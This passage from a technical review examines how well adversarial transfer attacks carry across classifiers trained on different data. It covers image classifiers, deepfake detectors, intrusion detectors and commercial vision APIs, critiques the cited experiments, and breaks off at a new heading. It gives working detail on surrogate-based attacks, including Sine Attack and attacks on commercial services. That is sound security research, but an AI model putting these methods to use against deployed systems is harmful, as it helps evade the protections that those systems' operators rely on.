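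*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a mechanism linking training data to the perturbations that work. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. Features then share directions, so changing one disturbs others. Correlations in the training data constrain how the features are arranged, and the arrangement determines which perturbations work. In synthetic tests, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements in two models became more similar. On this view, datasets with different correlations should produce different weaknesses, but the evidence for that comes from artificial data.

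### Decision boundaries that lie close together

A decision boundary separates the inputs that a model assigns to different classes. An attack succeeds on the surrogate when the perturbed input crosses the surrogate's boundary, and it transfers if that input has also crossed the victim's. Transfer therefore depends on the size of the perturbation as well as its direction.

Tramèr and colleagues first asked how many independent directions lead across the boundary. Suppose an attack along the gradient needs only a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget to succeed. Under the linear approximation, any direction with a cosine of at least $\alpha$ to the gradient also works if the attacker spends the whole budget. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1, so the number of such directions is at most

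$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor$$

as long as the input has that many dimensions. If a fifth of the budget is enough, there are 25 of them. A bigger budget lowers $\alpha$ and adds directions, which makes it likelier that some of them also work on another model.

They counted these directions for two pairs of MNIST networks. For fully connected networks, an average of 44.28 perpendicular perturbations fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of those also fooled the victim. A random perturbation from the space spanned by these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. Convolutional networks shared fewer directions, with 15.18 that fooled the surrogate and 2.24 that fooled the victim. The Euclidean budget of 5 was large. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over a 28 by 28 image, changes each pixel by about 0.18, nearly three times 16/255.

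Tramèr and colleagues then measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries were. Along an adversarial direction, the surrogate network's boundary was on average 1.64 from a test image and only 0.32 from the boundary of an undefended victim network. For a victim trained to resist attacks, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63. A perturbation of about 2.3, less than half the budget, would still reach both boundaries.

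Training on different datasets would presumably move the models' decision boundaries further apart. The attack would still transfer as long as the perturbation budget covered the distance to the surrogate's boundary plus the gap between the two boundaries. The same pair of models could therefore show strong transfer at a budget of 16/255 and weak transfer at 4/255. But the measurements compare different kinds of model on the same task, so they do not show how much a new dataset widens the gap.

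One result in the same paper ties transfer to a measurable property of the data. The attacker shifts each image along the difference between the average images of two classes, without using a surrogate model. For MNIST threes and sevens, a shift of length 4 cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. The supporting theorem requires that the victim's last layer be sensitive to the difference between the class averages in feature space, and that the earlier layers roughly preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network violated the second condition. An attacker with different images of the same classes could estimate the same shift if the class averages differ in a similar way in both datasets.

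### A task on which transfer fails

Two accurate but vulnerable models do not necessarily share adversarial examples, as Tramèr and colleagues showed by constructing a counterexample. On ordinary MNIST threes and sevens, however, a linear model and a quadratic model each scored above 98%, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them.

They then changed two pixels in the center of every image, giving them opposite signs in a three and the same sign in a seven. The product of the two pixels now predicts the class perfectly, but no linear model can use it, because neither pixel is informative alone. The quadratic model can compute the product and relies on it. Both models were still easy to attack, but the perturbation that fooled one no longer fooled the other. Fooling both required adding the two perturbations.

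Although these two models were trained on the same data, the example suggests how different datasets could prevent an attack from transferring. If the surrogate's training images contain a watermark that reveals the class and the victim's do not, an attack may use up its perturbation budget on the watermark and leave the victim unaffected. An attacker could avoid this problem by using several surrogates trained on different datasets.

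The kind of similarity that matters may depend on the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that a shared backbone, or underlying architecture, mattered more for one attack, AA, while pretraining and training data mattered more for another, CW–EOT. The proposed explanation is that models with the same backbone respond to inputs in similar ways, while models with overlapping data learn overlapping cues. The study did not measure gradients or representations, so this explanation remains a conjecture, but the results are a reason not to generalize from a single attack.

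### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

A small amount of adversarial training makes a model a better surrogate. In adversarial training, developers perturb the training images to raise the loss and teach the model to classify the perturbed images correctly. This discourages the model from relying on fragile patterns, so the improvement is surprising if transfer depends on those patterns.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, computed targeted attacks on ResNet-50 surrogates that differed in their training budget, the size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. They measured it in the Euclidean norm. The attack budget was 16/255 throughout. These are the shares of 1,000 ImageNet images that the victims assigned to the attacker's chosen class, in percent:

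| Victim | Standard surrogate | Training budget 0.1 | Training budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| EfficientNetB4 | 39.6 | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

CLIP is the most relevant victim model because it was trained on images paired with short descriptions, not on ImageNet labels. Attacks from the standard surrogate almost never fooled CLIP as intended, while those from the surrogate with a training budget of 1 succeeded on more than a quarter of the images. However, CLIP also differs from the surrogate in architecture and training objective. ViT, another transformer, was nearly as hard to attack from the standard surrogate, so that surrogate's low success rate against CLIP cannot be attributed to CLIP's training data alone.

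Springer and colleagues suggest that standard networks rely on largely different features from one another, while a slightly robust network relies on features that overlap with those of every network they tested. They checked this by perturbing one image until the surrogate's representation of it resembled that of another image, then comparing the victim's representations of the two. For VGG16, the average cosine similarity was 0.333 with a standard surrogate, 0.528 with a slightly robust one (training budget 0.1), and 0.333 with a very robust one (training budget 5). They think very robust surrogates ignore too many of the fragile patterns that ordinary victims use.

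Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall in transferability as a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and its gradient alignment with the victim. A loss is smooth if its gradient changes little as the input moves, which they measure by the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, so a perturbation depends less on details specific to that model. It also replaces natural training images with perturbed ones, and Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this shift in the data reduces alignment with normally trained victims. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of alignment when the training perturbations are small, but not when they are large. They got better surrogates by smoothing the model without altering its data, using penalties on its input gradients and a training method that favors flat minima.

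If this is right, robustness could help an attacker whose data differ from the victim's, since the attacker can make a model smooth without knowing the victim's dataset. But robustness cannot restore alignment lost because the datasets have different patterns.

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) also provides evidence that adversarially trained models make strong surrogates. It compared standard and adversarially trained versions of four small ImageNet architectures as surrogates, with a training budget of 2/255 and an attack budget of 16/255. Adversarially trained victims kept 48.1% accuracy under attacks from standard surrogates but only 13.2% under attacks from adversarially trained ones. The difference was much smaller for standard victims, at 32.9% against 26.6%. Images that a model misclassifies without an attack also lower its accuracy under attack, and the adversarially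 trained models misclassified between 28% and 50% of clean images, so it is safer to compare surrogates against the same victims than to compare the two groups of victims.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum seem to contradict this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). They ran nine untargeted attacks on 181 models, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the victims' average error rates in percent. For each dataset, the "defended surrogate" is the available defended model with median robustness.

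| Victims | No attack | Undefended surrogates | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0 | 77.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2 | 57.4 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |

Attacks worked best when the surrogate and victim were both defended or both undefended. Fenaux and colleagues then took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, one from each tenth of the robustness ranking, and used each to attack the other defended models. They found no significant link between a surrogate's robustness and its success, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack.

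This last result does not conflict with the findings on slight robustness. All ten surrogates were already defended, so the test did not cover the change from a standard model to a slightly robust one, where Springer and colleagues found the largest gains. The victim models were also defended, and a test with only ten surrogates could easily miss a moderate correlation.

The studies disagree about attacks on undefended victims. Awad and colleagues found adversarially trained surrogates slightly better than standard ones, while Fenaux and colleagues found them far worse. A likely reason is the attack budget, which on ImageNet was four times as large in the experiments of Awad and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues found on MNIST that attacks computed on smoother, more regularized surrogates need larger perturbations to succeed, so a small budget should put robust surrogates at a disadvantage.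 But the first two studies also used different attacks and trained their surrogates differently, and neither isolates the effect of the budget.

Fenaux and colleagues' results for one attack, LGV, suggest that the surrogate's degree of robustness also matters. LGV continues to train the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing the perturbation, which probably removes some of the surrogate's robustness. When the attacks started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV caused undefended victims to misclassify 95.5% of images, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%.

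## Same task, separately collected training data

If two models rely on the same fragile patterns and their decision boundaries lie close together, an attack should become less effective when the training data change, but still work to some extent. The simplest test is to train the surrogate and the victim on different examples of the same task.

### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues trained three small fully connected networks on their two halves of MNIST. Call them A, B and C. A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The attacks perturbed test images that none of the three had trained on, using either the smallest perturbation that fooled the surrogate or one amplified to a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel. These are the victims' error rates, in percent:

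| Surrogate → victim | What differs | Minimal perturbation | Amplified perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | layer sizes | 26.2 | 98 |
| B → A | layer sizes | 6.3 | 96 |
| A → C | training half | 5.9 | 43 |
| C → A | training half | 8.2 | 27 |
| B → C | both | 5.1 | 22 |
| C → B | both | 8.2 | 50 |
| Random noise | | 2.2–2.6 | 2.6–2.8 |

With the amplified perturbation, changing the layer sizes made almost no difference to the error rate on adversarial images, but training on the other half of the data cut it from nearly 100% to between 22% and 50%. By contrast, ordinary accuracy carried over almost intact, as each network misclassified only about 2.4% of the clean images in the half it had not seen.

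The perturbation sizes roughly indicate how far the boundaries moved. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the minimal perturbations had a Euclidean length of about 1.7 and the amplified ones 2.8. The amplified attack therefore went about 1.1 past the surrogate's boundary on average. C still classified 57% of A's amplified images correctly, so for those images its boundary was typically more than 1.1 beyond A's. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gap of only 0.32 between undefended MNIST models, though they used different networks and a different attack.

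The experiment used only one split and one network of each kind, so the spread between 22% and 50% may be due to chance. A and B also have similar architectures, so the table provides little evidence about the effect of a larger change in architecture.

### Cats and dogs of different breeds

In the bachelor's thesis *Black-box Adversarial Attacks using Substitute models*, Vigilanza Lorenzo (2022) trained surrogate and victim models to tell cats from dogs on different sets of images from the Oxford-IIIT Pets collection, which has 7,349 images of 37 breeds. The two training sets covered the same breeds, had ten breeds in common, or covered 18 breeds each with none in common. Transfer weakened as the overlap shrank, but even with no shared breeds, PGD attacks computed on a well-chosen surrogate could reduce a victim's accuracy from at least 97% to below 50%.

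This result is weaker evidence of transfer between disjoint datasets than it appears, because all the models began with weights trained on ImageNet, whose classes include more than a hundred dog breeds. Both models had therefore probably learned about many of the breeds missing from their own training sets, and from the same photographs. Vigilanza Lorenzo left every layer free to change during fine-tuning so that the weights would diverge, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.1 (25.5/255), and the experiment had no noise control.

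### Photographs from two search engines

The DUMB experiments of Alecci and colleagues are a much larger test. They cover three classification tasks (cats versus dogs, bikes versus motorbikes, and men versus women), each with one set of images from Bing and one from Google. For each task, the researchers trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each source separately at four levels of class balance, from 50/50 to 20/80, which produced 24 models per task and 72 in all. Every model served as a surrogate for attacks on all 24 models for its task.

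Six of the seven attacks use gradients, including FGSM, PGD and TIFGSM, a variant of FGSM designed to transfer by making the perturbation less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The seventh, Square, searches by trial and error using the surrogate's output scores. For most attacks, Alecci and colleagues chose the budget, up to 0.3, that worked best on the surrogate while keeping the average structural similarity to the original images at 0.4 or more (1 means identical). A budget of 0.3 is nearly five times 16/255, so some perturbations may have been easy to see.

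Architecture had the more visible effect. Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and victim shared an architecture, even if one was trained on images from Bing and the other on images from Google. When the architectures differed, the attacks mostly failed, and simple alterations such as blurring an image or covering part of it with a black square often did as well or better. Across all conditions, these alterations beat the seven computed attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, mostly where the architectures differed.

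Transfer also varied by task. Attacks transferred poorly between models that distinguished bikes from motorbikes almost perfectly. They transferred well between models that distinguished men from women, which made more mistakes. TIFGSM's success rate on the men and women task was close to 100% in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions.

### What the DUMB experiments can say about the data source

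Alecci and colleagues conclude that the source of the training data affects transfer. This is plausible, and the MNIST result also suggests it, but their statistical test does not address it. Among the models affected by the 20/80 class balance, they compared the success rates of surrogates trained on Bing images attacking victims trained on Google images with the success rates for the reverse. Both sets involve mismatched sources, so a difference between them would show only that the direction of the attack matters. Testing whether a mismatch matters would require comparing same-source pairs with cross-source pairs.

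It is also odd that the difference was reportedly significant for cats and dogs (p = 0.01), because the two plotted curves for that task almost overlap, while those for men and women visibly differ. The names of the tasks may have been swapped, or the smoothed curves may hide a real difference. The test also treats the success rates as independent, although many of them come from the same few models.

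For men and women, attacks worked better on victims trained on Google images. If the direction of attack does matter here, the reason may be that these victims were less accurate even on clean images. With balanced classes, for instance, AlexNet had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.86 when trained on Google images and 0.90 when trained on Bing images.

Directly comparing matched and mismatched sources can also mislead, because there is only one model for each combination of source, architecture and balance. When all three match, the surrogate and the victim are the same model. Changing only the source then replaces a white-box attack with a transfer attack, and success would probably fall even if the new model had learned from the same images. A fairer comparison uses pairs that already differ in class balance and measures how much further success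 falls when the source differs too.

The choice of attacked images may also make transfer across sources look better than it is. The images come from the surrogate's own source, and the filter that removes misclassified images appears to use the surrogate's predictions. A victim trained on the other source is therefore tested on unfamiliar photographs, and mistakes it would make without the perturbation may count as successful attacks. Photographs that appear in both datasets would also inflate transfer. The researchers removed duplicates within each dataset but describe no check between the two.

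In a follow-up, *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) give some results by type of mismatch, though for a defense, adversarial training. They kept the three tasks and retrained the models with nine forms of this defense, which gave 240 victims per task, including the undefended ones. In 20.53% of their assessments, the attack succeeded more often against the defended model than against the undefended one. They report that these failures concentrate where the surrogate and the victim differ most.

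Part of this concentration is simple arithmetic. Each surrogate faces six victim configurations that differ from it in both architecture and balance but share its source, and only one that matches it in everything. Adding up the published shares gives a clearer picture:

| Pairs of surrogate and victim | Share of comparisons | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Same source | 50% | 51.9% |
| Different source | 50% | 48.1% |
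| Same architecture | 33.3% | 18.7% |
| Different architecture | 66.7% | 81.3% |

The defense was more likely to backfire when the architectures differed, but not when the data sources differed. However, 72.5% of the failures involved attacks that had succeeded on at most a fifth of images before the defense, so a small change counted as a large relative loss. Against stronger attacks, Marchiori and colleagues found that adversarial training gave much less protection in the men-and-women task when the data sources differed.

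### Did the DUMB models share their starting weights?

Probably, within each architecture. Alecci and colleagues describe AlexNet, ResNet and VGG as models for fine-tuning, and Marchiori and colleagues write that they fine-tuned them. Neither paper names the starting weights, but ImageNet weights are the usual choice for these networks. The accuracy fits too. AlexNet reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 on cats and dogs with 7,000 training images, which would be hard to do from random weights. (The follow-up also mentions training from scratch, but this seems to mean only that adversarial training did not start from the finished undefended models.)

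If the models did start from ImageNet weights, a ResNet trained on Bing images and one trained on Google images began as copies of the same network, while a ResNet and a VGG did not. These shared starting weights could explain much of why architecture seemed to matter more than the image source. By contrast, for the MNIST networks, which were trained from scratch, the training half mattered more than the layer sizes. That comparison is loose, because two fully connected networks differ less than a ResNet and a VGG. Even so, the DUMB results are only weak evidence that the training data matter little. Repeating the experiment from random weights would help settle the question.

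### Deepfake detectors and a defense that does not carry over

Serrano and colleagues trained five detectors of manipulated faces (Xception, UCF, RECCE, SPSL and SRM) from scratch. They attacked the detectors at a budget of 9/255 with FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also alters an image's frequency content. They trained all five on FaceForensics++, so the experiment is useful here mainly as a test of whether adversarial training still protects a detector when the attacked images come from another dataset, Celeb-DF-V2.

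For each defense, the researchers retrained the detectors on a mix of 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The table gives success rates (%) averaged over the three attacks for some of the defenses. "Same" and "other" refer to whether the surrogate had the victim's architecture.

| Attacks used in training | FaceForensics++, same | FaceForensics++, other | Celeb-DF-V2, same | Celeb-DF-V2, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
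| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| FGSM | 31.5 | 37.1 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| FPBA | 28.6 | 44.3 | 47.5 | 51.7 |
| All three | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three, from all five detectors | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |

The defense helps a great deal on FaceForensics++, but on Celeb-DF-V2 it mostly does nothing or makes matters worse. Of the nine defenses the paper tabulates this way, only the two based on FPBA alone lowered the attack success rate on Celeb-DF-V2 in the same-architecture case. The researchers suggest that the retrained detectors overfit to the kinds of perturbation used in training.

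The very low rates on FaceForensics++ come from attacks computed on the original, undefended detectors, even in the case that Serrano and colleagues call white-box. The 1.1% therefore shows only that a retrained detector resists perturbations made for its undefended predecessor, and its training set included perturbations of this kind. An attacker who computed new perturbations on the retrained detector might succeed much more often.

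The rates on Celeb-DF-V2 also include errors the detectors would make without an attack, and random guessing would give 50%. An increase from 53.0% to 59.1% could reflect a stronger attack or more of these ordinary errors. The detectors' AUC on clean Celeb-DF-V2 images rose slightly after adversarial training, from 79.8 to between 81.7 and 82.9, which is some evidence against an increase in ordinary errors. But AUC measures how well a detector ranks images, and a detector's error rate also depends on the threshold used to separate real from fake.

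The paper's summary measure, the average relative reduction in attack success, can disagree with the change in the average success rate. In the same-architecture Celeb-DF-V2 case, PGD training raised the average success rate from 53.0% to 58.4%, but the paper reports a 10.3% reduction. This can happen if the reduction is computed for each detector and attack before averaging, so that large relative reductions for weak attacks outweigh increases for strong ones.

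### Network traffic

The sharpest reported drop in transferability across datasets comes from intrusion detection, where a classifier uses a summary of network traffic to decide whether the traffic is part of an attack. Patil, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used two standard datasets, CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. They trained a random forest and an XGBoost model, both of which combine many decision trees, on each dataset. They reduced the datasets to ten features with the same meaning in both so that all four models could read the same input.

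Decision trees have no useful gradients, so the researchers used BoundaryAttack, which needs only the surrogate's final predictions. It starts from an input that the surrogate misclassifies and moves it step by step toward the original, keeping the prediction wrong. The resulting examples succeeded 89–100% of the time on the other model trained on the same dataset, and 5–44% on models trained on the other dataset.

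These figures come from a conference abstract. They show that transfer fell steeply in this setup, since even the best cross-dataset pair, at 44%, was far below the worst pair within a dataset. But the abstract does not report the success rate for each pair, the perturbation size, a noise control, or how the researchers counted errors on clean data. The low rates might not mean that the victims were robust. A victim that labels almost all unfamiliar traffic as malicious would block most disguised attacks, but it would also block most unfamiliar harmless traffic.

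Patil and colleagues attribute the drop to a separation between the datasets. They found it using principal component analysis, which summarizes the features along the few directions in which they vary most. The separation is consistent with their explanation but does not prove it, because two datasets can lie far apart and still need the same rule to distinguish harmless from malicious traffic.

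### Why images and tables may give different answers

The image and tabular experiments differ in too many ways besides the type of data to conclude that attacks transfer easily across datasets for images and poorly for tabular data. Several of these differences would favor the image attacks.

One difference is the number of inputs. A 300 by 300 color image has 270,000 values, and a perturbation can add up tiny effects from all of them. A model with ten features has far fewer effects to add up. It can also have at most ten mutually perpendicular directions that fool it, so two models have fewer chances to share one.

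The attacks also differ in how far past the surrogate's decision boundary they go. BoundaryAttack stops close to it, as did the minimal perturbations on MNIST, which barely transferred between halves. Most image attacks use a fixed budget and may end up well past the boundary. A tree's prediction changes only when a feature crosses a learned threshold, so an example that just crosses the surrogate's threshold has no effect on a victim whose threshold is a little further away. Two tree models trained on the same traffic probably learn similar thresholds, which would explain why even BoundaryAttack's examples transferred so well within a dataset.

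Image classifiers also often start from the same pretrained ImageNet weights, as in the breed experiment and probably in DUMB, while tree models normally learn only from their own dataset. Photographs from different sources may also be more alike than traffic from different networks, where the same feature can have quite different typical values. A fairer comparison would use image models trained from scratch and attacks that go equally far past the surrogate's decision boundary.

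### Commercial services with unknown training data

An attacker who targets a commercial image service usually knows neither its training data nor its architecture. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked services from Google, Baidu, Amazon (AWS) and Alibaba (Aliyun) under these conditions. They trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 images each, and combined the surrogates with nine attacks to make 180 settings. In each setting they perturbed the same 200 photographs. The perturbation budget was 0.1, at which they could see mild noise in some images.

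Scoring the answers was difficult because the services return several labels with confidence scores, and their labels do not match ImageNet's. A service might label a picture of a baseball as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball". Mao and colleagues matched the labels by hand and counted an image as misclassified if no matching label passed a confidence threshold of 50% for Google and AWS, or 10% for Baidu and Aliyun. They warn against using the results to rank the services.

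They also tried a pattern that uses no gradients and randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by 0.1. They redrew it until it fooled the surrogate, up to 1,000 times. The table compares the percentage of images misclassified. The average covers all attacks from ResNet surrogates. The two FGSM columns are estimates made by adding up the effects in the paper's regressions.

| Service | Average attack | FGSM from ResNet | FGSM from VGG-16 | Random pattern |
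|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 31 | 45 | 39.1 |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 27 | 42 | 36.7 |
| AWS | 7.1 | 15 | 29 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 14 | 30 | 25.4 |

The random pattern did better than the average attack on all four services, partly because some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works on the surrogate. FGSM is the fairer comparison because, like the random pattern, it moves nearly every pixel by the full 0.1. FGSM from a ResNet still did worse than the random pattern, while FGSM from VGG-16 did better by about 5 to 12 percentage points. Even for the VGG-16 attack, most of the apparent success could therefore be damage that any noise of the same size would do.

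Mao and colleagues conclude instead that a perturbation's large Euclidean norm is itself a source of transferability. Across their attacks, the misclassification rate correlated above 0.8 with that norm and at most 0.41 with the perturbation's largest change to any pixel. But a noisier image is harder for any classifier, and a service can count as fooled merely because its confidence in the right label falls below the threshold. The random pattern depends little on the surrogate, so its success is poor evidence that the surrogate and the service share weaknesses.

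A service making the same mistake as the surrogate would be evidence of a shared weakness. On average, the services returned the surrogate's wrong label for 2.9% to 10.0% of the perturbed images. These matching errors are harder to explain by general damage to the images, but the paper doesn't report how often they occurred with the random pattern.

The researchers also tested gender classification on the three services that offered it, using surrogates trained on 10,000 photographs from Adience, another public collection. Average error rates under attack ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the person's gender. This test is the closest commercial counterpart to the men-and-women task in DUMB, where TIFGSM came close to 100% in half of the combinations. TIFGSM was not among the nine attacks tried on the services, so the gap cannot be attributed to the services' training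 data alone.

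## Training sets with different classes

Models trained on images from different search engines still predict from the same set of classes. If the surrogate was not trained on the victim's classes, the attacker must first decide what effect the attack should have on the surrogate.

Suppose a surrogate trained on fruit and musical instruments receives a photograph of a lighthouse. It will still divide its confidence between fruit and instruments, because a classifier's output probabilities always add up to 1. But there is no correct label $y$ to put into the loss. For an untargeted attack, one way around this is to make the surrogate as undecided as possible, by maximizing the entropy of its output probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

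$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when the surrogate assigns all probability to one class and highest when it assigns every class equal probability. The attacker can also push the surrogate away from its prediction on the clean image, even if that prediction was wrong.

A targeted attack needs an extra step because the surrogate has no output for the target class. The attacker has to choose a substitute from the surrogate's classes, one that the victim is likely to confuse with the target class.

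### Shared classes and shared images

Richards and colleagues varied the overlap in classes and the overlap in images separately. They used CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing in ten classes) and Mini-ImageNet (100 ImageNet classes at 84 by 84 pixels). The surrogate and victim had the same ResNet architecture and were both trained from scratch, so shared pretrained weights cannot explain any transfer. The attack was PGD with up to 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.3. The researchers ran each combination five times, choosing new random classes and images each time.

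These are the correlations between the attack's success and each kind of overlap:

| Dataset | Shared classes | Shared images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.22 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, attacks succeeded clearly more often when the models shared more training images, while shared classes had no consistent effect. On the ten-class datasets, success rose mainly with the number of shared classes, and on CIFAR-10 it fell as the models shared more images. Richards and colleagues had expected both kinds of overlap to help and have no explanation for the exceptions.

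Some of the exceptions may be due to chance. The CIFAR-100 experiment had five levels of each kind of overlap. If the correlations were calculated from the 25 averages, values between about −0.4 and 0.4 are weak evidence of any relationship. The two kinds of overlap are also linked, because models can share images only within shared classes. For example, models that share half of their classes and half of the images in those classes have only a quarter of their training images in common, and models that share one class in 50 have at most 2% in common.

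Results varied more from run to run when the models shared few classes, partly because the measure of success covers only test images from the shared classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so with one or two shared classes the result depends heavily on whether those classes are easy to attack. A real attacker faces the same uncertainty and also doesn't know which classes the victim model has learned.

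A budget of 0.3 is large for photographs if pixel values run from 0 to 1. If the researchers first standardized the pixel values, as is common, it would be closer to 19/255, but the paper does not specify the scale. The researchers did not include a random-noise control, so some of the lost accuracy may simply be due to image damage. Still, the attack's effect was limited. On Mini-ImageNet, with half the classes and three quarters of the images in common, it lowered accuracy by 35 percentage points, more than in any neighboring combination.

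Damage from noise cannot easily explain why transfer correlates strongly with shared training images, since noise does the same harm whatever the surrogate trained on. The number of steps is a bigger concern because I-FGSM already overfits to its surrogate after ten steps, so an attack with 1,000 steps may exaggerate how much transfer depends on shared training images. Richards and colleagues found that methods designed to improve transfer made little difference in attacks this long.

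### Hiding classes from the attack

An untargeted attack tends to take the easiest way out of the correct class. If the surrogate knows two similar dog breeds, the cheapest perturbation may turn one into the other, which is of little use against a victim that has learned only one of them. Richards and colleagues' masked PGD discourages this by hiding a random selection of the surrogate's classes and averaging over many such selections. In outline, each step becomes

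$$\delta \leftarrow \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(M_j \odot z(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where $z$ is the list of the surrogate's class scores, the random mask $M_j$ sets some of them to zero, and the clipping keeps every pixel within the budget. With 250 steps and 100 masks per step, one image takes 25,000 gradient computations.

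On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the masked attack's average success hardly depended on how many classes the models shared, but rose with the number of shared images. Richards and colleagues therefore suggest that an attacker test the attack on two of the attacker's own models that share few classes and no images. The result would be an estimated lower bound on success against a real victim, assuming the victim has a similar architecture and similar images.

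Richards and colleagues also adversarially trained both the surrogate and the victim on Mini-ImageNet. Under attack, these victims were less accurate than ordinarily trained ones in every combination, by up to 5.9 percentage points. The gap was smallest when the models had everything in common and tended to widen as they shared fewer classes (a correlation of −0.55). The researchers conclude that adversarial training can overfit to attacks based on the defender's own classes.

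However, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The paper measures an attack's success by the drop in accuracy, and by that measure the attacks were less successful overall against the adversarially trained victims. The surrogates were also adversarially trained, and slightly robust surrogates often produce perturbations that transfer better. An experiment that adversarially trained only the victim would be more informative.

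### Unknown classes and unknown image sizes

The attacker may not know the size of the victim's images either. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, adapted existing attacks to this situation. They resized each image to fit the surrogate, perturbed it to maximize the entropy of the surrogate's output, and returned it to its original size. They then changed every pixel by the full budget of 15/255 in the direction it had already moved. They attacked only images that the victim classified correctly before the attack.

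Image Classification Eraser (ICE) trains a surrogate that accepts images of any size and has 1,000 outputs that don't correspond to particular classes. Each training round perturbs a batch of images from the source datasets with one gradient step on the surrogate's entropy, then adjusts the surrogate's weights so that such perturbations do more harm to ordinary classifiers for those datasets.

ICE produced a similar texture for every picture, made up mainly of one sine wave in each color channel. This led Qin and colleagues to a simpler method, Sine Attack, which optimizes only nine numbers, three for each channel $j$:

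$$Z_j(u,v) = \sin(a_j u + b_j v + c_j)$$

$u$ and $v$ are a pixel's coordinates. Adding $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(Z_j)$ to the image covers it with diagonal stripes that repeat every five or six pixels. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three or four victim models. UAP is another universal perturbation, optimized on the same source data but not limited to sine waves.

| Source data | Victim's data | FGSM | UAP | ICE | Sine Attack |
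|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 61.0 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CUB, a set of bird species | 23.2 | 32.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet subsets | CIFAR-100 | 56.2 | 64.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-10 and two ImageNet subsets | Other ImageNet classes | 7.7 | 18.0 | 33.7 | 35.1 |

FGSM transferred well from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, which have different classes but come from the same larger collection of tiny photographs. It almost failed against the ImageNet victims, even though two of its three surrogates had trained on other ImageNet classes. Those two surrogates used images 56 and 84 pixels across, compared with 224 or 299 for the victims, so image size may have mattered more than the classes. Similarly, when Qin and colleagues added the 84-pixel surrogate to the CIFAR-10 one, FGSM's average success against CIFAR-100 victims fell from 61.0% to 44.4%, while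 PGD's barely changed.

The amount of distortion explains much of these results. Without the final step that increases the distortion to the full budget, PGD's average success from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 fell from 48.2% to 13.1%, and ICE's from 69.3% to 26.0%. The CIFAR-100 victim models were also fragile, with clean accuracies of 44% to 69%. No attack succeeded on more than 19% of images against two adversarially trained victims.

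Qin and colleagues did not test random noise, but FGSM partly serves as a control because it also changes nearly every pixel by 15/255. On the bird pictures, FGSM succeeded less than a third as often as Sine Attack, so the perturbation's pattern matters as well as its size. Nine numbers cannot encode much about a victim model's classes, so the stripes more likely overwhelm textures that many classifiers rely on. An untargeted attack can do that without any information about the classes.

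### Aiming at a class the surrogate has never learned

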